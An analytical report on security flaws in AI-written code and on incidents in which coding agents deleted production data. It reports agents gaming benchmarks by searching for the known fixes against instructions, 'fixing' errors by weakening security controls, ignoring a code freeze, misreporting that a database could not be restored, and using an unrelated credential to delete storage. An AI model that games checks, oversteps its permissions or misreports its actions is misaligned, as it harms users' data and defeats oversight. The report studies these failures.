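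Newer models have done better. The security company Endor Labs has extended SusVibes to 200 tasks and tests new agents as they come out. The first two rows below are from its *AI Code Security Benchmark* and the third is from its *Claude Fable 5, take two* (2026). The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Agent and model | Date (2026) | Feature works | Works and is secure | Share of working features that are vulnerable |
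|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 84.9% | 11.2% | 87% |
| Cursor, Claude Fable 5 | June | 72.6% | 29% | 60% |

Between the first two rows, the agents became much better at writing features that work, but the share of those features that were vulnerable stayed the same. Security did improve with Fable 5, and Endor Labs' *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* reports that Fable 5.1 leads on both measures. The program that runs the model also matters, since Fable 5 placed in the middle of the table when it ran in Claude Code.

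The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The correct fixes are public, and agents have found ways to use them. Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?* describes agents that searched a project's version history for the fix despite explicit instructions not to, so the company added a check for cheating. A later post, Endor Labs' *Recall, not reasoning*, reports that some scores were still too high and that the scoring had also made mistakes in both directions. The March post listed the run in the second row at 7.8% secure, and the later leaderboard lists it at 11.2%, probably because of such corrections. That change is as large as many of the differences between neighbouring agents.

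### What the rates refer to

These percentages don't measure the share of all AI-written code that is vulnerable, because every test described so far uses tasks in which a particular flaw is possible and usually easy to introduce. Many everyday programming tasks, such as changing the layout of a page or adding up a column of figures, offer no opportunity for such a flaw. If one task in 20 were security-sensitive, and models introduced a flaw in 44% of those and in none of the others, about 2% of all tasks would end in a vulnerability. The one in 20 is a made-up figure, and the true share surely differs between a bank and a photo gallery, but any realistic share would bring the overall rate far below 44%.

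Most finished applications could have a vulnerability somewhere even if most individual suggestions are harmless. At a flaw rate of 2% per task, a program that took 100 such tasks to build would have about an 87% chance of containing at least one flaw, if the flaws were independent.

The tests also provide little evidence about whether models are worse than people. SusVibes cannot settle this because it includes only features that a human programmer got wrong at first, so the human record on those first attempts is zero out of 186 by construction. Majdinasab and colleagues describe a similar comparison by Asare and colleagues, who gave Copilot code at the point where a person had once introduced a vulnerability. Copilot reproduced the flaw in 33% of cases, wrote the corrected version in 25%, and wrote something else in the other 42%. It did not repeat every human mistake, but because the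 researchers chose the samples for those mistakes, the comparison leaves out all the cases in which the person got it right and Copilot might not have.

The lack of a human baseline matters less for deciding whether a model should be allowed to run commands, because that depends on how many of the model's errors a person would have stopped.

### Developers with and without an assistant

Flaws in generated code do not necessarily make the finished software less secure, because developers may correct them during review, as Deng, Fan and Meng point out in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026). To learn whether developers do so, researchers have to examine the final code that people submit.

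Two experiments on whether AI assistants lead people to write less secure code reached different conclusions. Perry and colleagues compared people who completed programming tasks with and without an assistant. According to Majdinasab and colleagues' summary, those with access to one of OpenAI's code models wrote significantly less secure code. Sandoval and colleagues, in *Lost at C*, found only a small effect.

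Both results can be right, because the effect of an assistant depends on what people would have written without it. Suppose unaided programmers make a certain mistake in 40% of their attempts and the assistant suggests it equally often. Developers who accept every suggestion unread will make it no more often than those without an assistant, so an experiment will show no effect. If unaided programmers make the mistake only 10% of the time, accepting every suggestion unread would raise the rate to 40%. Even developers who caught half of the bad suggestions would still make it 20% of the time, twice the unaided rate.

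The size of the effect therefore does not show how often developers catch flawed suggestions. Such experiments are a good guide to whether a company should adopt an assistant, but a poor guide to how much protection it loses when an agent no longer needs a developer's approval. To measure that loss, researchers would have to log each vulnerable suggestion and check whether it survives into the finished code.

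The kind of flaw probably matters as well. A memory error may crash the program during testing, which will lead the developer to look for the cause. Weak password storage causes no trouble until somebody steals the database. The same developers would therefore tend to look vigilant in an experiment full of flaws that show up in testing and careless in one full of flaws that stay hidden.

Jahromi and colleagues cite work by Klemmer and colleagues which suggests that developers who review AI-generated code may overestimate their ability to find its security problems. Surikov cites a study by Ji and colleagues in which automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, led developers to skip critical review and to rate AI-generated code as more secure than human code. If so, asking developers whether they check their suggestions would overstate how well they check them.

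Results from the era of code completion may also be too optimistic when applied to agents. A developer can read a three-line suggestion in a few seconds. The reference solutions in SusVibes average 175 lines, often in more than one file, and belong to projects that average 236,000 lines. A developer reviewing a change like that can still reject it, but judging it well takes far more work, because the developer has to find the one missing check, often in code that somebody else wrote.

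### What the right to reject is worth

Developers reject code suggestions for many reasons. The code may do the wrong thing, be in the wrong style, or appear after they have already decided what to type. They can judge at a glance whether a suggestion is useful, but often not whether it is secure. A low acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that developers are careful or that they reject most of the flaws.

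Suppose a developer sees 1,000 suggestions, of which 100 are vulnerable, and accepts 300. If vulnerable and sound suggestions look equally useful, about 30 of the accepted ones will be vulnerable, the same 10% share as among all the suggestions. If the developer spots every flaw, none will be. If the vulnerable suggestions tend to be shorter and simpler because they leave out a check, the developer may prefer them and accept 45 of them. The overall acceptance rate is 30% in all three cases, so a study of security needs separate acceptance rates for vulnerable and sound suggestions.

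Even in the first case, rejection keeps 70 of the 100 vulnerable suggestions out of the file. But the developer still needs the code, and their own version or the next suggestion may have the same flaw. The number of flaws in the finished program depends on what replaces the rejected code, which an acceptance rate does not measure.

SusVibes provides figures for this problem. A developer who ran the tests on each feature from SWE-agent and kept whatever passed would reject 43% of the agent's work, but about 79% of what remained would be vulnerable. The tests remove broken features, but all the vulnerabilities in working features, which are the ones that could reach users, get past the check. In terms of the worked example, giving the agent the right to deploy would therefore multiply the resulting harm by one, leaving it unchanged.

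A reviewer who looks specifically for security flaws could do much better. An experiment by Blain and Noiseux provides some evidence for this. They asked five models to review the security of 89 of the models' own programs, each with a proven flaw, and the models recognised 70 (79%) as vulnerable. If a reviewer stopped the same share of flaws, about 21% would get through, and removing the reviewer would multiply the harm by almost five. However, the experiment included no sound programs, so it did not measure how often the models would raise false alarms, and a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%.

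But this kind of review does not need a developer with the right to reject code. A company can run it on an agent's code before deployment and block anything that fails. Surikov tested a similar setup, in which a second model reviewed each draft and the first model repaired it using the findings of both the reviewer and the scanners. The share of programs in which the scanners found no flaws rose from between 31% and 54% to between 65% and 75%, depending on the model. Part of that gain is unsurprising, because the same scanners supplied findings and graded the repairs. In 15% to 22% of cases, the repair also introduced a type of flaw that the draft did not have.

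For insecure code, much of the protection that people attribute to a developer's right to reject suggestions may come from the tests, scans and reviews between writing code and releasing it. A team can keep these checks when it moves to an agent, or drop them while a developer still approves every line.

This reasoning applies to vulnerabilities, and it would be a mistake to apply the numbers to destructive commands. None of these experiments tested whether people notice that a command points at the wrong database. Such a command is usually a single line, so it is easier to read than a 175-line feature, but its danger may depend on a setting in another file. Rejecting the command also prevents the damage outright, whereas someone still has to write a replacement for rejected code.

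## Insecure AI-written code found in released software

Once a developer accepts an insecure suggestion, it looks like any other code in the project. Researchers must therefore identify which code a model wrote before they can count how many such flaws reach released software. They have relied on comments in which developers credit a tool, tool signatures in a project's version history, and the style of the code. These methods find different code by different people, so the rates they produce are hard to compare.

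### Flaws in public repositories

In an early study, Fu, Liang and colleagues searched GitHub projects for code that developers had attributed to Copilot and checked it with static analysis tools, which look for flaws without running the program. Schreiber and Tippe extended this approach to four AI tools in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025). In February 2024 they searched GitHub for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" and "using GitHub Copilot", which gave 82,413 results. They removed duplicates, documents, tiny files and files in languages that CodeQL, a static analysis tool, could not scan, then kept only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, which left 7,703 files. They dropped 586 of those because the phrase was not in a comment.

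CodeQL found at least one security weakness in 861 of the remaining 7,117 files, or 12.1%. The paper's abstract mentions only the larger total of 7,703 files, which would make the rate 11.2%.

This is far below the rates in laboratory tests, where every task offers an opportunity for a flaw. The GitHub files contain all kinds of code, and their developers may have corrected some flaws before publishing. The study's data don't show how much each of these lowered the rate. A model also may not have written all the flawed lines. Schreiber and Tippe assumed that the AI-written part began at the comment but did not establish where it ended. The median distance from the comment to the first weakness was 43 lines, and a person may have been writing the code by then. The sample is also old and skewed. About 92% of the files credited ChatGPT, and Schreiber and Tippe suspect that students and inexperienced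 programmers are more likely than others to leave such a comment.

Many newer AI coding tools label the commits (recorded code changes) they make, for example by listing themselves as co-author. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, used these labels to collect 302,579 commits from 6,299 fairly popular projects. They scanned the affected files before and after each commit and counted only new problems on lines the commit had changed. The scanner Semgrep reported a new security issue in 5,142 commits (1.7%). AI-written commits introduced about 1.5 security issues for every one they fixed.

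Many of these issues are not vulnerabilities. The most common warning, 38% of the total, concerns code that assembles a file path from parts, which is dangerous only if an attacker can control one of the parts. When two of the researchers checked 99 issues of all types by hand, 14 were false alarms. The study included no human-written commits for comparison, so the ratio of 1.5 may be normal for any project that is adding features.

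Its data on how long problems last are more useful. Of the issues that AI-written commits had introduced less than three months earlier, 21.3% were still in the latest version of the project, compared with 22.8% of issues more than nine months old. If developers kept removing issues at the rate needed to clear four-fifths of the youngest ones, almost none would be left after nine months. Developers seem to either remove a problem early or leave it for a long time. The figures cover all issues, nearly nine in ten of which concern style and maintenance, and developers may treat security issues differently. But if the pattern holds for vulnerabilities too, an average repair time would understate how long attackers have to find the ones that remain.

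Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, built a detector to identify unlabelled AI-written code from the code itself. They applied it to the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, from January 2022 to mid-2025, and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to published vulnerabilities. For each period, they estimated the share of vulnerabilities that AI-written code had introduced and the share of fixes it had supplied.

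In early 2022, AI-written code accounted for about 25% of both introduced vulnerabilities and repairs, and by the middle of that year both shares had fallen to about 12%. The repair share was three to five percentage points higher throughout the year, and it stayed higher for most of 2023 and 2024. Both shares rose sharply from 2025, which Wang, Yu and colleagues treat as the period of autonomous agents, and the repair share rose more. They conclude that agents have become a net benefit to security. Yet in their breakdown by programming language, AI-written code accounted for a larger share of introduced vulnerabilities than of repairs in every language, by 0.4 percentage points in Rust and 7.6 in C#.

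The detector is too inaccurate for a gap of a few points between introduction and repair to mean much. In a test on equal numbers of human-written and AI-written files, it was right 72% of the time, and its scores imply that it misclassified about 29% of the human-written files as AI-written. In the real projects it labelled 25% of Java files and 27% of C files as AI-written, roughly what that error rate would produce if people had written all of them. It also put AI's contribution at 60% to 68% throughout 2022, although ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. One possible reason is that the human-written test files all date from 2008 to 2010, so the detector may partly be distinguishing old code from new.

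One comparison in the study is less vulnerable to this problem. Attackers could exploit 86.8% of the supposedly AI-introduced vulnerabilities over a network, compared with 80.8% of the human ones. Severity scores were nearly the same. Random labelling errors would make the two groups look more alike, so the real gap could be wider. But the gap could also arise because people use AI more for web applications, which already run on a network.

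### Applications that agents wrote

Deng and colleagues studied whole applications built with Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds web applications from a description. They included a project only if an AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code carried an AI signature. Of the 9,041 projects that qualified, about 11% had a working public website. The researchers picked 200 of these at random.

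Four combinations of AI agents and security instructions audited each application and produced 11,150 reports. After merging duplicates and discarding flaws that the AI had not introduced, the researchers had 2,125 candidates. Another agent then tried to trigger each one on the live site with a harmless probe. Two researchers reviewed what was left and accepted a flaw only if both judged it exploitable. This process confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 182 of the 200 applications (91%) had at least one. The researchers rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities high or critical.

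This is much stronger evidence of danger than a scanner's warning, because the researchers tested the flaws against running systems. The gap between 91% and Schreiber and Tippe's 12.1% is mostly due to counting applications rather than files. If each file independently had a 12.1% chance of containing a flaw, an application with 20 files would have a 92% chance of containing at least one. The median application in Deng and colleagues' collection had 100 files. The researchers did not audit human-written applications in the same way, so the study does not show how many of these flaws a small team of people would have left in a website built in a hurry.

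Missing access checks were the largest group, at 28.6% of the vulnerabilities. One application went online with code that logged in anyone who supplied a registered email address. The code included a note to developers to add password verification later. A reviewer would not need security expertise to question this. In another application, the agent wrote a check for a secret key and applied it to new functions, but left 11 older ones open.

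### From a flaw to a loss

The best public record of AI-written flaws in released software is Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, which scanned 46,831 entries in public vulnerability databases. From 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, it listed 78 vulnerabilities introduced by AI-written code, 43 of them of high or critical severity.

According to Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar*, the project's software traces a vulnerability by finding the commit that fixed it and then identifying which earlier commit last changed the repaired lines. It checks that earlier commit for an AI tool's signature. If there is one, a language model judges whether the commit caused the vulnerability or only touched the same file. AI authorship is therefore fairly certain for the listed cases, though the model may misjudge some of the causes.

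The count is a minimum because the scanning software needs a fix to start from, and only 24% of the scanned entries came with one. Developers can also remove the signatures. The AI assistant OpenClaw has more than 300 security advisories, and its developers are known to rely heavily on AI. The scanning project could confirm that AI wrote the flawed code in only about 20 of those cases because most of the traces were gone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the scanning project, told the magazine that the true number across open-source software was probably between 400 and 700, five to ten times the number detected. He extrapolated from projects like OpenClaw, which may not be typical.

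The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* notes that the March count exceeded the total for 2025. By then, more AI-written code was in use, and people had had more time to find older flaws. A few projects can also account for much of such a small count. Five of the ten most recent entries on the dashboard concerned OpenClaw.

The record is nearly useless for comparing suggestion tools with agents. Zhao said that Claude Code always leaves a signature, while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. A developer could accept a vulnerable completion, publish it and later fix it without leaving any sign that a model was involved. The same flaw from an agent would probably be counted, so the count would include more agent cases even if both kinds of tool caused equal harm.

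The Radar also counts flaws and gives no figure for attacks. The security company VulnCheck looked at 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had *discovered* with the help of AI in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. If that rate also applied to AI-written vulnerabilities, the Radar's 78 cases would include one exploited flaw, and Zhao's 400 to 700 would include between five and nine. The true rate could well differ, but a researcher looking for attacks on AI-written code in these databases should expect to find only a few.

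The documented cases fit this picture, in that the exposure is clear and the misuse is not:

- A published vulnerability record, CVE-2025-48757, describes sites generated by Lovable whose databases had inadequate rules about who could read which rows. Anyone could read users' data without logging in. The record has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but a severity score measures what an attacker could do, and it is no evidence that anyone stole the data. The sites came from Lovable, so AI involvement is certain, although the platform's defaults and the site owners' own settings may have contributed.
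- One of the applications that Deng and colleagues found was a healthcare provider's platform that exposed a large volume of customer information. They also found a flaw that let an outsider run commands on an application's server and take full control of it. AI authorship is well established here, because the researchers checked the commits that introduced the flaws. They report what an outsider could reach and do not say that anyone before them had reached it.
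- In Microsoft's open-source program Data Formulator, a commit signed by Copilot put a table name supplied by the user directly into a database query, a possible SQL injection. It stayed there for several weeks until the maintainer rewrote the code. Liu and colleagues, who describe the case, mention no attack.

The published evidence does not show that any of these caused actual harm, though people may have been harmed. Before anyone can count a data theft as harm from AI-written code, the site's operator has to notice it, which may require access logs that a small site does not keep. Someone then has to find the flaw that the thief used, trace it to a commit and find an AI signature there. The patients or customers whose data leaked usually cannot do this because they have no access to the code. The operator can, but has little reason to publish the result. Flaws on a single company's website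 often never enter a public database, so the Radar cannot trace them.

These gaps could hide a large amount of harm or very little, so the number of confirmed losses is a bad estimate of the total. Comparing it with a list of deletions by agents would be misleading, because those deletions are much easier to notice and trace.

### When agents merge their own code

If an agent had written, approved and deployed the insecure line in Data Formulator, the flaw would have been the same, but fewer people would have had a chance to catch it. How much that matters depends on how carefully people check agents' code now, and in many projects they hardly check it at all.

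*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines 33,596 pull requests that agents opened in popular GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and in another 23% all the reviewers were AI agents. People took part in the remaining 16%. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites Duma and colleagues' figure of 61.4% without human review, which probably comes from the same data. A maintainer may read a change and merge it without leaving a comment, so the true share with some human oversight is probably higher than 16%. But when people did take part, they often steered the agent instead of examining its code, according to findings by Duma and colleagues reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

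Review of agents' pull requests has become more common. In May 2025, 34% of projects that received pull requests from agents merged all of them without review, but only 13% did in February 2026, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). Projects also seem to choose what to check. Among those that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. This is sensible for ordinary bugs, since a bad test rarely reaches users, but it offers less protection against vulnerabilities, which can be in changes that look routine. Agents' pull requests had a shorter median time to merge than people's in every month of the study.

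*Who Pays the Review Cost?* also summarises a study by Zhong and colleagues that provides some evidence in the other direction. They analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. Both results can be true, because many agents' changes get no review and those that are reviewed may take more work.

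Reviews by other agents are a doubtful substitute for human review. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 pull requests and found that projects merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. Among 98 unmerged pull requests reviewed only by AI, 60% had received feedback that was mostly unhelpful, with less than a third of it useful. A maintainer who gets mostly irrelevant comments may start to ignore them, including the rare one about a missing access check. But the study did not test whether the AI reviewers caught vulnerabilities, and they could be good at that while commenting too much on everything else.

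Suppose a human reviewer stops half of the vulnerabilities in the pull requests they review, as in the earlier worked example, but reviews only 16% of agents' pull requests, as in the review figures. Then 92% of the vulnerabilities get through, and letting the agents merge everything themselves would increase the harm by only about 9%. In a project where a person reviews every change, letting agents merge everything would double the harm. The 50% is invented, and none of these studies measured how many vulnerabilities reviewers of agents' code stop.

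After code is merged, a security team might still scan it or a tester might try to break in before it reaches users. An agent with permission to deploy can release the code within minutes, leaving little time for such checks. The applications that Deng and colleagues audited come close to this situation. Half of the 9,041 projects in the full collection went from first to last commit in about eight days or less, and the researchers infer from this that careful review before release was unlikely.

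Agents working in a loop also introduced some flaws that a single suggestion would be less likely to contain. Deng and colleagues attribute 100 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities to repairs that removed a visible error by weakening a security control. In one case, the login service returned an error, and the agent added a second login route with a fixed username and password written into the code. The error disappeared and the application worked, so an agent judging by the result would have had no reason to stop. A developer shown the same change as a suggestion might have accepted it too, but would at least have had a chance to see it before the application went online.

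## Reported cases of agents deleting data or breaking production systems

Reports of agents destroying data tend to explain how an error led to the loss in more detail than reports of AI-written vulnerabilities do, because deletions are easier to notice and trace. In the four best-known cases, people close to the event have described what the agent did and what it could access.

### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

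Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, spent nine days in July 2025 using Replit's agent to build a web app, a front end for a collection of business contacts. Replit also hosted the app and its database. Lemkin told the agent to make no further changes. When he returned to the project, the records were gone, according to a Fast Company report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

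The agent first told Lemkin that something had apparently cleared the data. According to 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, it later wrote that it had run "npm run db:push" without permission because it had panicked. A command with this name usually changes a database's structure to match the description in the code, and it can delete tables in the process. But the agent also wrote that it had panicked because its database queries came back empty. If the records had disappeared by then, this command cannot have deleted them. A language model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation, which may be false. The agent's statement about which command it ran is better evidence than its stated reason, because the conversation given to the model normally still includes earlier commands.

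The agent could write to the production database while working on the development version because the two versions shared one database, which SaaStr admits its team never imagined. The freeze did not stop the agent because it existed only as text in the conversation. Lemkin had repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters, but Replit had no setting to enforce it. A tool that could only make suggestions could not have broken the freeze.

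The deletion removed records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent called the lost records months of work, and some reports repeated the phrase, although the project was nine days old.

When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent incorrectly told him that a rollback would not work and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Fast Company credits Replit with the recovery. SaaStr calls the agent's statement deception but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so ignorance would explain the statement equally well. Either way, a user who believed the statement might have given up on recoverable data.

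The evidence that the agent deleted the data is strong. Lemkin published his chats, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted data from the production database. He promised a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. The exact cause is much less certain because the published accounts rely on the agent's explanation. In response, Replit began giving every app separate development and production databases, which would have prevented the loss whatever the agent's reason for running the command.

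### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud, AWS. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it has created in a *state file*. To save $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev put the new site in the same Terraform setup as his course platform, although Claude advised him to keep them separate. Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes what followed:

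1. Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build a second copy.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but some duplicates already existed. He told Claude to identify them and delete only those.
3. Meanwhile, he fetched the old Terraform folder so that Claude could compare the two sets of resources. Claude unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
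4. Claude wrote that it would use "terraform destroy", because it would be cleaner to remove the resources with the program that had created them. The command deleted everything in the old state file, including the production database, the network and the load balancers.

This is a plain wrong-target error. With the newer state file, the same command would have removed the duplicates, as Grigorev wanted.

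The agent had credentials for the production account and ran Terraform with automatic approval. Without that option, "terraform destroy" lists what it will delete and waits for the user to type "yes". Grigorev had already spotted a problem that evening from a surprising list of resources, so he might have spotted this one if he had seen his database on a list. But he had read Claude's announcement, found it logical and let the agent continue. He was an experienced user who teaches Terraform in his own courses, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He might well have run the command himself if Claude had only suggested it.

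Neither Terraform nor AWS was set to protect the database from deletion, and the automatic backups were deleted with it. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, including 1,943,200 rows in one table. Grigorev thought he could work out a recovery plan for the course then in progress, but the data from older courses would have been lost permanently. AWS staff then found a snapshot that he could not see from his own account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. To get a faster response, he had upgraded to a support plan that adds about 10% to his cloud bill.

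Grigorev's account is first-hand and detailed, and more credible because he blames himself, but it is still one man's reconstruction of a confusing night. On 18 March, Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, leaving out the shared setup, the old state file Grigorev handed over and the command he watched the agent run.

Afterwards he stopped letting the agent run Terraform or write Terraform files. Claude now helps generate a plan, which he reviews before typing the commands himself.

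### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in staging, the company's test environment. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane (2026) reports that the agent ran into mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk at the hosting company Railway.

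To do this, the agent needed an API token, a key that lets a program give Railway instructions. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token for managing web addresses, but Railway accepted it for any operation. The agent sent one deletion request, and nine seconds later the production volume was deleted.

The agent was overeager in deleting a disk to fix a credentials problem, since nobody had asked it to delete anything. It also had the wrong target, and later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A suggestion tool could not have found and used the key without Crane's involvement.

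Crane writes that every Railway token gives its holder complete control. In Railway's public reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab answers that customers can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make this choice obvious. These limits control where a token works more than what it can do there. Limiting the token to staging would have protected production, but a token used to manage web addresses in production might still have been able to delete a production disk.

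Railway gave customers who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway's staff knew about the difference. On 13 April another customer lost a volume in the same way, and an employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. Railway extended the window to the API after the PocketOS case. Cursor, in its standing instructions, and PocketOS, in its project rules, had also told the agent to avoid destructive commands, but only as text in the prompt.

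The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, the date given in AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. Crane's account matches this date. He wrote on a Saturday that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, and he placed it one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

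The accounts also differ on what PocketOS lost, mainly because the situation changed over the weekend. At first, the newest backup Crane could use was three months old. Restoring it let his customers work again, but without their recent bookings. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. On 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS got all of it back.

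The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary dated 27 April, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The data was still missing when Crane wrote his post, but the loss turned out to be temporary. The 30 hours were the time between the deletion and his post, not the length of the outage. The remaining harm was a weekend of disrupted business, mostly for rental companies that had not chosen to use an agent. Jarmak probably describes the same nine-second deletion. If so, the backups that seemed lost were not the last copy.

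The recovery may have depended partly on luck or publicity. Railway keeps backups at another site for disasters such as fires, but an employee had told the customer in the 13 April case that a deletion through the API was permanent. According to ChatAI, Crane's post had 4.5 million views. Another customer later cited the PocketOS case when asking Railway for the same kind of recovery after an accidental deletion (docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). A company cannot count on such a recovery when deciding how much access to give an agent.

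This case has the best evidence of the four for how the deletion happened. Crane had contacted lawyers and blamed Railway, and Railway had its reputation to protect, but both published the same deletion command and agree that it took effect immediately. The agent's written "confession", which gave Crane's post its title, adds little to this evidence. It helps document the agent's guess about staging, but its list of broken rules could be a model's response to an angry user.

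### The AWS outage linked to Kiro, December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells a coding agent called Kiro and also uses it internally. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro make changes to the system behind Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend on AWS. According to the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which cites four people familiar with the matter, Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption to Cost Explorer lasted 13 hours.

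Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. A second person normally has to approve such changes, but the engineers had not required that in this case.

The damage was small. Amazon writes that the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. The region was in mainland China. Neither account mentions lost data or explains how engineers restored the service. The Financial Times contrasts the event with a 15-hour AWS failure in October 2025 that took ChatGPT offline.

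Amazon publicly rejected the newspaper's explanation. It blamed user error in the form of misconfigured access controls, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon acknowledged to the Financial Times that AI tools were involved, but called this a coincidence. It did not deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment. The broad role made the deletion possible, and Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage, but this does not show that an engineer would have chosen to delete the environment. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

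It is also unclear whether anyone approved the deletion. Kiro requests approval by default, but users can change that setting. If the engineer approved the deletion, the case is weak evidence about agents acting alone. The engineer may instead have turned off the requests, so that nobody reviewed the deletion before it happened. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", which suggests the second possibility.

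Amazon and the newspaper also disagreed about which part of the company had a second outage. Three employees linked that outage to an older tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon said the claim that it affected AWS was entirely false, and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The newspaper's sources are anonymous and Amazon sells the tool, so neither is an ideal source. Both agree on the service, the month, the use of an AI tool and the excessive permissions. Most likely, the permissions made the outage possible and the agent's choice caused it. Amazon now requires peer review for access to production, which is consistent with this explanation because it limits what a careless engineer can do and also puts a person back between an agent's choice and its effect.

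### Later cases in 2026

More reports appeared in the second half of 2026, most with weaker evidence. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* each retell a developer's Reddit post. The Reddit post behind TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* has since disappeared, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* relies on TechRadar.

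The deletions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better supported, because several users reported them within days and OpenAI responded. 24 Kanal's *Будьте осторожны* (2026) describes emptied home directories, the folders that hold a user's personal files, on Mac and Linux computers where Codex had full access. DoNews' *OpenAI回应GPT-5.6 Sol误删用户文件事件*, a machine-written news brief, reports that OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux attributed the deletions to a mistake with $HOME, the setting programs use to find the home directory. The sandbox and the automatic review were both off in the affected sessions.

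| Date and agent | Loss | Mistake | Recovery | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July, GPT-5.6 Sol | Home directories of several users | Overwrote the setting for the folder's location | Some users reported permanent loss | 24 Kanal, DoNews |
| July, Claude Opus 5 | All 22 tables of a personal web project | Gave a database tool the production database as a disposable one | Partial, from backups and other copies | Antipov |
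| August, Claude Opus 5 | A Windows user's whole profile folder | Took the folder for a misplaced backup | Not reported | Tom's Hardware |
| September, Claude Code | 48,218 files in 103 seconds, plus the project's history | Followed Windows junctions, which are links between folders, into live files | Project history unrecoverable | TechRadar, SC Media UK |
| October, unnamed agent (disputed) | The finished edit of a television season | Unknown | Editors must recut it from raw footage | Tom's Hardware |

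OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. *大模型安全拉响警报* (Li, 2026) describes an example from the system card, OpenAI's report on its tests of the model. A user told the model to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in the cloud) named 1, 2 and 3. The model could not find them and deleted machines 5, 6 and 7 instead. It also stopped processes that were running, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost. OpenAI expected destructive actions to be rare but found that the model went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did. A finding from repeatable tests is better evidence of a tendency than a few viral posts, which report only the sessions that went wrong.

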